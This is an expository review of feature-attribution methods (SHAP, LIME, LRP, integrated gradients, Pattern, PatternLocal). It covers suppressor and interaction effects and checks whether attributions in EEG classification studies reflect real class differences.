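A suppressor needs another feature that already differs between the classes. In an interaction, neither feature has to. The two coins whose disagreement determines the label are an example, which computer scientists call exclusive-or. With heads as +1 and tails as −1, the product of the coins gives the class:

| X₁ | X₂ | X₁ × X₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
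| +1 | +1 | +1 | agree |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | agree |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | disagree |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | disagree |

It matters here that the features are coded as −1 and +1. Martin and Haufe use the product of two features coded as 0 and 1, and state that neither feature is informative alone. That is wrong with their coding, because the product is always 0 when either feature is 0, but it is true with −1 and +1.

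Continuous features can behave the same way. Suppose two standardised band magnitudes have a correlation of +0.8 during music and −0.8 at rest, and each is normally distributed with the same mean and spread in both classes. No test of either magnitude alone can find a difference, but in a scatter plot of both, the two classes form a cross. A classifier that answers "music" whenever the product of the two values is positive would be right 80% of the time.

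The product is also a feature, so researchers can test it. In this example it averages +0.8 during music and −0.8 at rest, with a standard deviation of 1.28 in each class, so d = 1.25. With 20 people in each class, t would typically be about 4. Researchers should subtract each feature's mean before multiplying, or a difference in one feature's mean will carry over into the product.

Choosing which pair to test is harder. The 84 magnitude features in the EEGminer study's support vector machine form 3,486 pairs, and testing them all brings back the multiple-testing problem. Some interactions also involve three or more features. For example, if the class is the product of three fair coins, each scored +1 or −1, every single coin and every pair has the same distribution in both classes.

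A linear classifier cannot use exclusive-or, because neither feature consistently raises or lowers the score. EEGminer's last step is close to a linear classifier, so a pure interaction between two of its features cannot explain why either got a weight. However, its correlation features already multiply the signals from two electrodes. If music changes how the two signals vary together but not the strength of either, the correlation feature will differ between classes but the magnitude features will not.

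### Features that differ but get no weight

Suppose alpha at O2 correlates with the class at 0.30, and alpha at O1 is a slightly noisy copy that correlates with alpha at O2 at 0.95. The copy's correlation with the class is then 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. These correlations with the class correspond to d = 0.63 and d = 0.59, and with hundreds of people both class differences would be highly significant.

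The copy's partial correlation with the class, given the original, is zero, because 0.285 − 0.95 × 0.30 = 0. The best linear model would therefore give the copy no weight, even without a penalty. In a finite sample, the copy would usually get a small weight by chance, but an L1 penalty like EEGminer's tends to remove it.

A redundant feature can even get a weight with the wrong sign. Suppose two features correlate with the class at 0.30 and 0.28, and with each other at 0.98. The best linear weights are then 0.65 and −0.35. Both features are higher during music, but a high value of the weaker one shifts the prediction towards rest, because its weight mainly serves to cancel noise the two features share. A penalty as small as EEGminer's would still leave that weight at about −0.30.

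The direction of a difference is therefore worth checking as well as its size. In the EEGminer study's comparison of women and men, all seven top correlation features differed between the groups in the direction their weights implied. If all seven were pure suppressors, their differences would be due to chance, and all seven directions would match the weights only about once in 128 cases, so it is unlikely that the whole list consists of suppressors. The match is only weak evidence against overfitting, because a model that has fitted noise also tends to have weights that match the direction of the noise.

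Weichwald and colleagues found a likely case of redundancy in real EEG. They analysed recordings from 17 men who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement, and measured alpha in six components of the signal. Alpha differed between the two instructions in all six components, but a random forest depended measurably on only two, which came from brain areas for movement and vision.

The researchers conclude that the other four components responded only indirectly, because of changes elsewhere in the brain. This is plausible, but it assumes that those four added nothing. The researchers treated p > 0.10 as enough evidence for this, and one of the four had p = 0.126. A larger study might have found that the forest used that component too.

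### Which attributions credit a suppressor

The statistical association property allows a feature a non-zero score only if the feature and the class are dependent, so it rules out credit for suppressors. In practice, a score counts as non-zero only if it differs from zero by more than chance. A method may still give a zero score to a redundant feature that differs between the classes. Exclusive-or is a harder case, because any method that credits the two coins violates the property, even though they are the only source of information about the class. Martin and Haufe accept the property's purpose but argue that a complete method has to consider features jointly.

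Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the results of common explanation methods in the two-feature example. The table shows these results for the best classifier, whose weights are 0.70 and −0.71. For methods that explain single predictions, it uses the music recording with X₁ = −0.5 and X₂ = −1.2, which has a score of 0.50.

| Method | Result for the suppressor X₂ |
|---|---|
| Weight or gradient | −0.71 |
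| LIME | roughly proportional to the weight |
| SHAP, filling in missing features regardless of the others | +0.85 |
| SHAP, filling in values that fit the others | +0.44 |
| Permutation importance | a loss of 16 percentage points of accuracy |
| Counterfactual explanation | a change from −1.20 to −0.84 |
| FIRM | 0 |
| Pattern | 0 |

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. FIRM measures how much the model's average output varies with a feature's value. Here, X₁ tends to be high when X₂ is high, and their contributions to the score cancel on average. Wilming and colleagues also show that integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input, assigns importance to the suppressor. LRP does too, because in a linear model its scores reduce to the weights, as Haufe and colleagues note in their 2026 paper.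 According to *Feature salience*, later work has extended the finding to non-linear settings.

X₁ also gets different values from the two versions of SHAP, −0.35 from the version that ignores the other features and +0.06 from the other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice between them a source of controversy and repeats Chen and colleagues' labels, "true to the model" and "true to the data". The second label is easy to misread, because that version accounts for the correlations between features but still gives X₂ most of the credit for this prediction, although X₂ does not differ between the classes.

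Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that avoids this. They ask what breakfast would add if someone had set a patient's glucose to the observed level, rather than what it adds once we have observed that level. Glucose would then no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so it would create no link between them, and breakfast gets a score of zero. The method requires a diagram of what causes what, which researchers rarely have for dozens of EEG features.

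### When crediting the suppressor is correct

If an attribution is meant to describe the model, an attribution of zero for X₂ would be a mistake, because an engineer needs to know that the classifier depends on that electrode. If the electrode failed and always recorded zero, accuracy would fall from 97% to 87%. If a new headset made the noise in the two features uncorrelated, accuracy would fall to 81%, and if the correlation changed from 0.8 to −0.8, it would fall to 74%. Comparing music with rest would not reveal this risk, since X₂ could look the same in both classes in all three cases.

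Weichwald and colleagues also defend suppressors as scientifically useful. They prefer to say that these features provide "brain state context", whereas other researchers had called them confounds. A feature that helps to decode the stimulus without responding to it must be related to other brain activity that does respond. They blame careless interpretation rather than the model.

In the 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues reply that people usually want an explanation to do more than describe the model. Suppose a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance or to remove the influence of sex from another feature, such as a biased test score. The weight is the same kind of number in both cases, so we can only tell them apart by looking at the data. Even "the model uses the feature" is ambiguous. In the heartbeat example, the sensor has a large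 weight, but the model uses it to make the output independent of the heartbeat.

A non-zero weight on X₂ shows that changing X₂ while keeping X₁ fixed would change the model's output. Researchers make an error if they report that weight as evidence that X₂ differs between music and rest, which they have to check separately.

### Why removing the feature does not settle it

A common way to check an attribution is to delete the feature and see whether accuracy falls. In the worked example, it does:

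| Change to the model or data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Weight of X₂ set to zero | 87% |
| Model retrained without X₂ | 87% |
| X₂ shuffled among recordings | 81% |
| Model trained on X₂ alone | 50% |

Shuffling X₂ reduces accuracy more than deleting it because the model still subtracts X₂, and the shuffled values add noise instead of removing it. All three ways of removing X₂ show that it was useful to this model, but not why. If X₂ were replaced with an independent feature whose class means were 2.98 standard deviations apart, the best model would again have an accuracy of 97%, falling to 87% without that feature. The same loss of accuracy can therefore occur whether a feature's class means are identical or very different.

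By contrast, deleting a redundant feature leaves accuracy unchanged even though the feature differs between the classes, because the model can use a near-copy instead. Training a model on the feature alone is more informative here, since that model's accuracy will be above chance.

Researchers also use deletion to judge attribution methods, calling a method faithful if removing the features it ranks highest makes the model's predictions worse. Wilming and colleagues object that a method which credits X₂ will pass this test, even though X₂ does not differ between classes.

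### Turning weights into patterns

In 2013, Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction now known as Pattern. Weights describe how to combine the features to produce the output, whereas Pattern estimates how much each feature tends to change when the output changes.

Write ŝ for the model's output, w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. The slope of the best straight line for predicting feature Xⱼ from ŝ is

aⱼ = cov(Xⱼ, ŝ) / var(ŝ)

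Since ŝ is a weighted sum, its covariance with Xⱼ is a weighted sum of covariances:

cov(Xⱼ, ŝ) = w₁cov(Xⱼ, X₁) + w₂cov(Xⱼ, X₂)

For all features at once, this means multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, the table of variances and covariances. In the worked example, X₁ has a variance of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, because it contains the class as well as the noise. The variance of X₂ is 0.5 and their covariance is 0.506, so

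cov(X₁, ŝ) = 1.8 × 0.703 − 0.506 × 0.711 = 0.91

cov(X₂, ŝ) = 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711 = 0

Dividing by var(ŝ), which is 0.64, gives a pattern of 1.42 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. The value for X₂, the suppressor, is 0 because its negative weight exactly cancels the contribution from its correlation with X₁.

For a linear model fitted by least squares, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives each feature's covariance with the label. When the classes are equal in size and coded as ±1, this covariance is half the difference between the class means. Pattern then reproduces the difference in means that a t-test examines and, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, contains no more information than an analysis of one feature at a time.

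An L1 penalty changes this only slightly. If EEGminer's output were exactly linear in its standardised features, each feature's covariance with the output could differ from its covariance with the label by at most γ/2, which is 0.001 for the magnitude model on music and rest. Calculating Pattern on the training data would therefore be nearly the same as comparing the class means there, and it would be circular in the same way.

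An L1 penalty does not make the weights easier to interpret. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels containing a signal, a distractor and other noise. Logistic regression with this penalty still gave large weights to an area that contained only the distractor. On average, the weights correlated at 0.65 with the true map of the signal, while the patterns calculated from linear classifiers correlated at 0.96 or higher.

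Pattern has the opposite weakness as a description of the model. Suppose the features are standardised, and a model gives alpha at O2 a weight of 1 and ignores the noisy copy at O1. The pattern is then 1 for O2 and 0.95 for O1, so the copy looks almost as important, although changing it would not affect the output. Pattern also gives zero to both features in exclusive-or. Later versions such as PatternLocal extend the idea to non-linear models.

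*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests a different remedy, transforming the features before training so that they are uncorrelated. In the worked example, the result depends on the transformation. Replacing X₁ with X₁ − 1.01X₂ removes the noise, so the weight of X₂ drops to zero. If researchers instead replace X₂ with X₂ − 0.28X₁, this adds part of the signal to X₂, which then gets a nonzero weight. Choosing the right transformation therefore requires knowing which feature is the suppressor.

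### Choosing the next test

Comparing a feature's attribution with its class difference gives four possible outcomes. Weichwald and colleagues use a similar grid, based on whether a feature varies with the condition and whether the best classifier needs it. Each outcome could have more than one cause, so it needs a further test, preferably on held-out people. In the worked example, X₂ would keep its partial correlation of about −0.70 in new people, while the partial correlation of a feature the model picked because of noise would fall to around zero.

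Theta at P7 would be a good feature to test, because EEGminer used it although the grand averages showed an increase in alpha instead. Researchers could calculate theta's partial correlation with the class (music or rest), controlling first for alpha at P7 and then for all the other features in the model. If the correlation disappeared when they controlled for alpha, theta was probably a proxy for alpha. If theta did not differ between the classes but had a clear partial correlation, it was probably a suppressor.

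| Attributed? | Differs? | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The feature carries information about the class, from the brain or an artefact; it differs but mainly cancels noise | Compare the direction of the difference with the sign of the weight; if they disagree, calculate the partial correlation |
| Yes | No | Suppressor; interaction; a difference in shape that the test missed; fitted noise; too few people | Partial correlation for a suppressor; scatter plot of the pair and a test on the product for an interaction; model retrained on other people for fitted noise |
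| No | Yes | Near-copy of another feature; a difference that this type of model cannot use; a difference too weak to outweigh the penalty | Model retrained without the suspected near-copy, or on this feature alone |
| No | No | Irrelevant feature; interaction that a linear model cannot use; too few people | Scatter plot and a test on the product with a plausible partner; non-linear model retrained on the same features; equivalence test for the feature's own difference |

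## What have studies found when they compared attributions with the data?

Some researchers build a dataset in which they choose which features differ between the classes, then check whether attributions find those features. Others explain a classifier of real recordings and compare the result with averages, statistical tests or earlier findings. Popular attribution methods have often done badly in tests with planted features, while studies of brain recordings mostly report agreement.

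### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The experiment in *Feature salience* used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark covered the same part of 80% of the dog pictures but only 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a clue to the class. In another version half of each class had the watermark, and in a third no picture did. The researchers trained image classifiers on each version and tested them on all three. The table shows the AUC, the probability that a classifier's scores rank a random dog and a random cat correctly:

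| Watermark in training | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it equally on both | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Equally on both | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The classifiers in the top row had learned to use the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the class. If attributions reflected what a model had learned about the classes, they should have assigned the watermark much more importance in these classifiers than in those trained on the evenly divided data.

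To measure this, the researchers took every test picture with and without the watermark and calculated

relative importance = (average importance inside the watermark area) / (average importance over the whole picture)

They did this for five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, a version of SHAP and two versions of LRP. The ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, whichever data the classifier had been trained on. The presence of the watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²). Whether the training data had linked the watermark to dogs or spread it evenly explained only 2% to 3%. All five methods gave slightly more importance to the watermark when it was informative, but the difference was too small to identify a clue reliably.

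The 3% figure excludes the classifiers trained on pictures without watermarks. When the researchers compared these classifiers with the others, the training data explained up to 33% of the variation, and they gave the watermark the most importance. The watermark carried no information about the class for them, but their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had it. Some of that importance may therefore have described the model correctly, even though it did not reflect a class difference.

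Much of the pattern did not need a model at all. A standard edge-detecting filter also produced higher values in the watermarked area, and so did the raw brightness of the pixels. One likely reason is that several attribution methods multiply the model's sensitivity to a pixel by the pixel's value. In a linear model, integrated gradients with a reference value of zero gives

importance of xⱼ = wⱼ × xⱼ

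If a pixel's importance is its value times its weight, a bright pixel with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 has an importance of 0.09. If a programmer stores the same picture with 1 for black instead of white, the value becomes 0.1 and the weight −0.1, so the importance changes to −0.01, even though the picture and the classifier's decision are unchanged.

When the researchers inverted the coding, SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. The other version of LRP still gave it more.

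A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. The AUC of classifiers that had learned to associate brightness with the class fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the association disappeared. But the importance that four of the five methods assigned to the lightness channel mainly tracked the brightness of the test picture.

The study used one type of network with the attribution methods at default settings, and it did not measure how much importance the methods gave the animals. The R² values also depend on the design, since a fainter watermark would have explained less of the variation, and one that appeared on every dog and no cat might have made the training data matter more.

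In EEG, slow rhythms usually have larger values than fast ones, so an attribution that multiplies by the value could favour slow rhythms, just as it favours bright pixels. EEGminer's attributions avoid this problem because they are weights of standardised features and do not depend on the values in any one recording.

### Planted suppressors

A 2021 benchmark by Wilming and colleagues tested whether attributions can ignore suppressor variables. In its 8 × 8 pixel images, a signal that depended on the class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore did not differ between the classes, but a model could use it to cancel the distractor in the upper left.

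The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 pictures at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them, which were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strongest. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel received more importance than an uninformative one, which would be 0.5 if importance were assigned at random. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and Pattern and FIRM came close to 1. Permutation importance and LRP gave the suppressor corner much more importance than the lower left corner, which contained the signal without any distractor.

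Pattern's success is less impressive than it looks because, for a linear model, the method is close to a direct comparison of the classes, which is also how the benchmark defines the right answer. The failed methods' results are more informative, because they show that an explanation can be misleading even when the classifier is nearly perfect.

Pattern is also limited to linear models and gives one map for the whole dataset. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced PatternLocal to correct explanations of single predictions:

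1. Fit a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around the input, as LIME does. This gives a local weight for each feature.
2. Apply these weights to real examples from the training data, which gives each example a local score ỹ.
3. Count the examples closest to the input most heavily.
4. Calculate how strongly each feature varies with ỹ among these examples.

The corrected importance of feature j is

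aⱼ = cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (var(ỹ) + λ)

where λ is a small constant that keeps the result stable when there are few nearby examples.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate this with two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d. The class depends on whether the signals have the same sign, and the features are

x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The best classifier uses (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. For an input with s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0.5 and d = 0.3, the local weights are 0.5 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 0.5 for x₃, so the suppressor x₃ looks as important as x₁. Multiplying the weights by the covariances changes them to 0.5, 1 and 0. Neither x₁ nor x₂ differs between the classes on its own, but PatternLocal can still assign them importance because each has a consistent effect on the output near a particular input.

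According to Gjølbye and colleagues, the suppressor's score is zero for any neighbourhood that treats all directions alike. This is true only if the features vary together among nearby examples as they do in the whole dataset, and in a small neighbourhood they don't. If the signals and the distractor are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the neighbourhood is a bell curve of the same width, x₃ still gets 18% of the score of x₂. As the neighbourhood shrinks, this share rises back to the original 50%. Researchers therefore have to compromise between a local explanation and one free of suppressors.

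The main test used 40,000 pictures with shapes hidden in noise. Smoothing the noise turned some background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal outperformed six other attribution methods and two edge filters when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes moved and rotated. The edge filters did as well or better only for moving shapes in smoothed noise. The researchers tuned the methods on separate pictures with known answers, which is impossible with real recordings. This may have favoured PatternLocal, which had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and some methods had none.

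Another test added artificial lesions to brain scans of healthy adults, and the class was the shape of the lesions. The error in the table is the average distance the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the greatest distance within the picture.

| Method | Error, all areas | Error, top areas only | Importance outside lesions, top areas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.17 | 0.10 | 83% |
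| LIME | 0.17 | 0.20 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.17 | 54% |

On the scans with lesions, PatternLocal had the smallest error only when Gjølbye and colleagues ignored every area with an importance below 0.9 out of 1. Even then, most of the importance it assigned was outside the lesions, partly because it scored whole patches of the scan instead of single pixels. Their conclusion that it "consistently outperforms existing methods" is true for most of the hidden shapes but not for the lesions.

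### Responses to faces

SHERPA (SHAP-driven ERP analysis) uses attributions to choose which electrodes and moments in a recording to examine. Its developers tested whether it would find the N170, a well-known response to faces about 170 milliseconds after the picture appears. They used recordings of 26 people who had looked at normal, blurred and scrambled pictures of faces, with 60 trials of each. A neural network classified single trials by picture type with 64% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and SHAP estimated how much each electrode contributed at each moment.

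The developers compared the result with two analyses of the same recordings. In a conventional analysis, they chose electrodes based on earlier studies and a time window by looking at the curves. The response differed between the three kinds of picture (p = 0.007). A cluster permutation test also showed a significant difference. The developers concluded that all three approaches had identified the N170.

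They judged this agreement from scalp maps without calculating it, and it was weaker than their conclusion suggests. SHERPA's window ran from 136 to 176 milliseconds and the conventional window from 165 to 205, so they overlapped by only 11 milliseconds. SHERPA's most important electrodes were in the middle and on the right of the back of the head, while the N170 is strongest towards the sides. Researchers who study the N170 usually leave out the middle electrodes because the effect is weaker there. The cluster test's map used SHERPA's own window, so it could not confirm the timing.

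"Considerable overlap" between two maps should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. The top tenth of SHERPA's 128 electrodes is about 13. If a significant cluster covered half of the scalp, six or seven of those 13 would fall inside it on average, even if the SHAP ranking were random. Because neighbouring electrodes have similar values, chance could easily produce a much larger overlap.

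SHAP values for normal faces had a second peak at 293 milliseconds, slightly higher than the first. The average responses to the three kinds of picture were similar at that point, and the response to blurred faces was the largest. The developers suggest that SHERPA detected a separate stage of face processing that averages cannot show. That is possible, but a suppressor or an interaction could also make a feature important without a visible class difference, and they did not test for either. SHAP values describe the network's output, so they do not support the developers' claim that a response with twice the SHAP value is twice as important for the brain process under study.

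### Rare letters

The P3b is a brain response that appears roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after a rare stimulus that a person is looking for. In *An application of Integrated Gradients for the analysis of the P3b*, Marochko and Longo used public recordings of 34 people who watched a series of letters and pressed one key for a target letter and another for the rest. They turned the signal from Pz, an electrode on the upper back of the head, into time-frequency images and trained a network to recognise the targets. The network was right 63% of the time.

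The dataset contained 1,768 images for training, 408 for validation and 544 for testing. That is exactly 52, 12 and 16 images for each of the 34 people, so the same people were apparently in all three sets. The accuracy is therefore probably a poor measure of how well the classifier would work on new people.

Marochko and Longo drew the areas with the highest integrated gradients over the average image and judged the match by eye. For correctly recognised targets, the network relied on slow activity between about 150 and 450 milliseconds, which includes much of the period when the P3b is expected. They made these maps from the training data, so some of the highlighted areas may reflect noise that the network had memorised.

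They also averaged the raw signal separately for correct and incorrect classifications, and found the largest P3b in the correctly recognised targets. This result is partly circular. If the network classifies a recording as a target when it contains a strong P3b, the correctly recognised targets will have a stronger P3b than the missed ones because they were selected for it. Comparing all targets with all other letters would have shown whether the feature differed between the classes.

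Marochko, Rogala and Longo (2025) later asked whether a virtual reality headset spoils EEG recordings (*Integrated gradients for enhanced interpretation of P3b-ERP classifiers trained with EEG-superlets*). They trained a network to distinguish recordings made with the headset from ordinary ones, explained it with integrated gradients, and used an equivalence test (TOST) to check whether the two kinds of recording were statistically similar. The test compares the recordings only with each other, so it cannot show whether the attributions are right. It could also find the averages equivalent even if the network told the recordings apart by combining many differences that are each negligible.

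### Alzheimer's disease

*Aggregating XAI-based explanations to identify spectral–spatial patterns* (Rejer, Gago and Marozas, 2026) used resting recordings from 35 people with Alzheimer's disease and 28 healthy people. The best network took as input the strength of each frequency from 4 to 30 Hz at 19 electrodes, and was 95.8% accurate on people outside the training data. The creators of the dataset had reported 77% accuracy for the same two groups with a different method.

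Rejer and colleagues explained individual recordings with LIME and averaged the resulting maps for each class. They argue that this works for EEG because an electrode is in the same place on every head, whereas an object can be anywhere in a photograph. Averaging should then cancel noise in the individual explanations, as it does in a grand average. However, it cannot remove a suppressor that the network uses for every participant, so LIME's poor results with planted suppressors are relevant, even though those tests used much simpler data.

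The researchers compared the averaged LIME maps with the averaged inputs and with earlier findings. Alzheimer's disease typically slows the EEG, with more delta and theta and less alpha and beta. The maps fitted this pattern, including weaker alpha at the back of the head. They also highlighted more specific features that were harder to see in the averaged inputs, such as a reduction in beta that was stronger on one side.

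Rejer and colleagues measured more than the other researchers did. They report that the maps were stable across folds, did not depend much on LIME's settings, looked similar for new people and agreed with SHAP. They also tested whether changing the highlighted areas affected the network's output. These checks all concern the explanations or the network, and none measures whether the highlighted features differ between patients and healthy people. The less familiar features would be the most interesting to test for such differences, in people whose recordings were not used to find them.

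Rejer and colleagues left out delta because its strong values had dominated the network's inputs. This was reasonable, but it removed one of the best-known signs of the disease from the comparison. The three remaining bands, theta, alpha and beta, all belong to the textbook pattern, so any frequency the network relied on would have matched that pattern in some way. Only the location or direction of a change could have contradicted it.

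### A heartbeat as a known answer

The heart produces an electrical signal that reaches the scalp, so real EEG recordings contain at least one feature whose source is known. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used this heart signal to test LRP on LaBraM, an EEG foundation model. Such a model first learns from a large collection of unlabelled recordings (2,500 hours for LaBraM), and researchers then adapt it to a specific task.

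The task was to detect when the heart beat from the EEG of 41 people in virtual reality, eight of whom the researchers kept for testing. The model reached a UAR of about 0.75, and LRP placed nearly all the importance at Iz, a low electrode at the back of the head. This matched expectations, because Iz was the electrode nearest to the heart, where the heart's signal should be strongest.

The test is convincing about the location, but it cannot show whether LRP highlights Iz because the signal there is informative or because it is strong. Iz is also close to the neck muscles and may have large signals for reasons other than heartbeats. To check this, the researchers could retrain the model with the heartbeat labels moved to random times. If LRP still highlighted Iz, the cause would be the signal there and not what the model had learned about heartbeats.

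The same study found the apparent shortcut, eye movements towards the cue, in the fist-movement task described earlier. Reliance on this shortcut does not fully explain why most of the models failed. The people in the test set saw the same cues, so a model that could detect their eye movements should have done better than guessing. It is more plausible that the two successful models used the shortcut. Comparing the raw signals near the eyes between left and right trials would show whether it was available.

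Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues also trained models to recognise whether people felt excited. The models were right only about 55% of the time, but several runs gave almost the same map. In some runs, positive and negative importance were swapped. The models therefore relied on similar parts of the data in these runs, but the maps could not be used to predict whether a signal should be stronger or weaker during excitement. Ludwig and colleagues could check the direction of each difference as well as its presence because EEGminer's weights indicate which direction to expect.

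The researchers first identified these patterns by eye, then assessed statistically how consistently they recurred. Consistency between runs helps rule out an accident of training, but all the runs used data from the same people.

### When equally accurate models disagree

Each of these studies on brain recordings explained one type of network. Another type of classifier can be just as accurate and rely on different features. Suppose alpha is always 1 during music and 0 at rest, while theta is 0 or 2 equally often during music and always 1 at rest. A linear classifier has to use alpha, because theta has the same mean in both classes. A neural network could instead use theta's distance from 1. Both would be right every time, including on new people, but attributions would identify only alpha as important for the linear classifier and only theta for the network.

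A t-test would find a significant difference between the classes in the linear classifier's feature but not in theta, the network's feature. Someone who had explained only the network might therefore conclude that the attribution method had failed, even though theta's distribution does differ between the classes and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect it. Explaining only the linear classifier would give no reason to look at theta.

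Two nearly identical features can cause the same disagreement. A linear model with an L1 penalty may keep only one of them, while a random forest tends to use both because its trees choose among different features.

Checking one model can therefore show that the features on its list differ between the classes, but not that the list includes every feature that differs, or that another model would rank them in the same order. Rejer and colleagues trained four types of network on data from the same people, so they could have compared the features each relied on, but they explained only the most accurate network. Its LIME and SHAP maps agreed, but because both methods described the same network, this agreement does not show whether the other three relied on the same frequencies.

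Researchers can explain several types of model and test every feature that ranks highly in at least one of them, correcting for the larger number of tests. Features that rank highly in all the models are less likely to reflect a quirk of one training method. They may still be suppressors, because cancelling noise improves any model that can do it. They may also be noise if all the models were trained on the same small sample.

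### Planted answers and real recordings

The planted tests are strong evidence against the rule that a feature with high importance always differs between the classes. One highly rated feature that the researchers know to be the same in both classes is enough to disprove the rule, however many other examples fit it. The tests are much weaker evidence about how often the rule fails in practice. Photographs have sharp edges and bright areas that EEG lacks, and Wilming and colleagues built their suppressor to be useful. They warn that their numbers may not apply to other kinds of data. A method can also fail these tests while describing the model accurately, because the tests count only class differences as correct.

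The studies of brain recordings have realistic noise, but the researchers did not know which features the explanations should have found. They judged the explanations against the literature instead, in a way that made failure almost impossible. SHERPA's early peak counted as a confirmation because it resembled the N170, and its late peak counted as a discovery because it did not resemble anything in the averages. Rejer and colleagues likewise treat the familiar parts of their maps as validation and the unfamiliar parts as candidates for new hypotheses. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues treat one electrode that the literature links to excitement as reassuring, and a less familiar group of electrodes as a possible new finding. Each interpretation is reasonable by itself, but none of the three groups specified which map would have counted against the method.

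Attributions are also more likely to match the literature on features that are easy to see. Researchers discovered the N170 and the slowing in Alzheimer's disease because both are large enough to appear in averages. If attributions respond to strong signals as they did to the watermark, they will tend to highlight these features whether or not the model learned anything from them.

A better test would add a known signal to real recordings. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did this with recordings from electrodes inside one patient's brain, but they added the artificial signal to only one of the two conditions. The watermark experiment suggests another version that uses two datasets. In the first, researchers could add a short burst of beta at one electrode to 80% of the music recordings and 20% of the rest recordings. In the second, they could add it to half of each. The burst would be equally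 strong in both datasets, but only in the first would it appear more often in one class than the other. If the burst received nearly as much importance in a model trained on the second dataset as in one trained on the first, the attribution would be a poor guide to class differences in those recordings, even if its other results closely matched the textbook.
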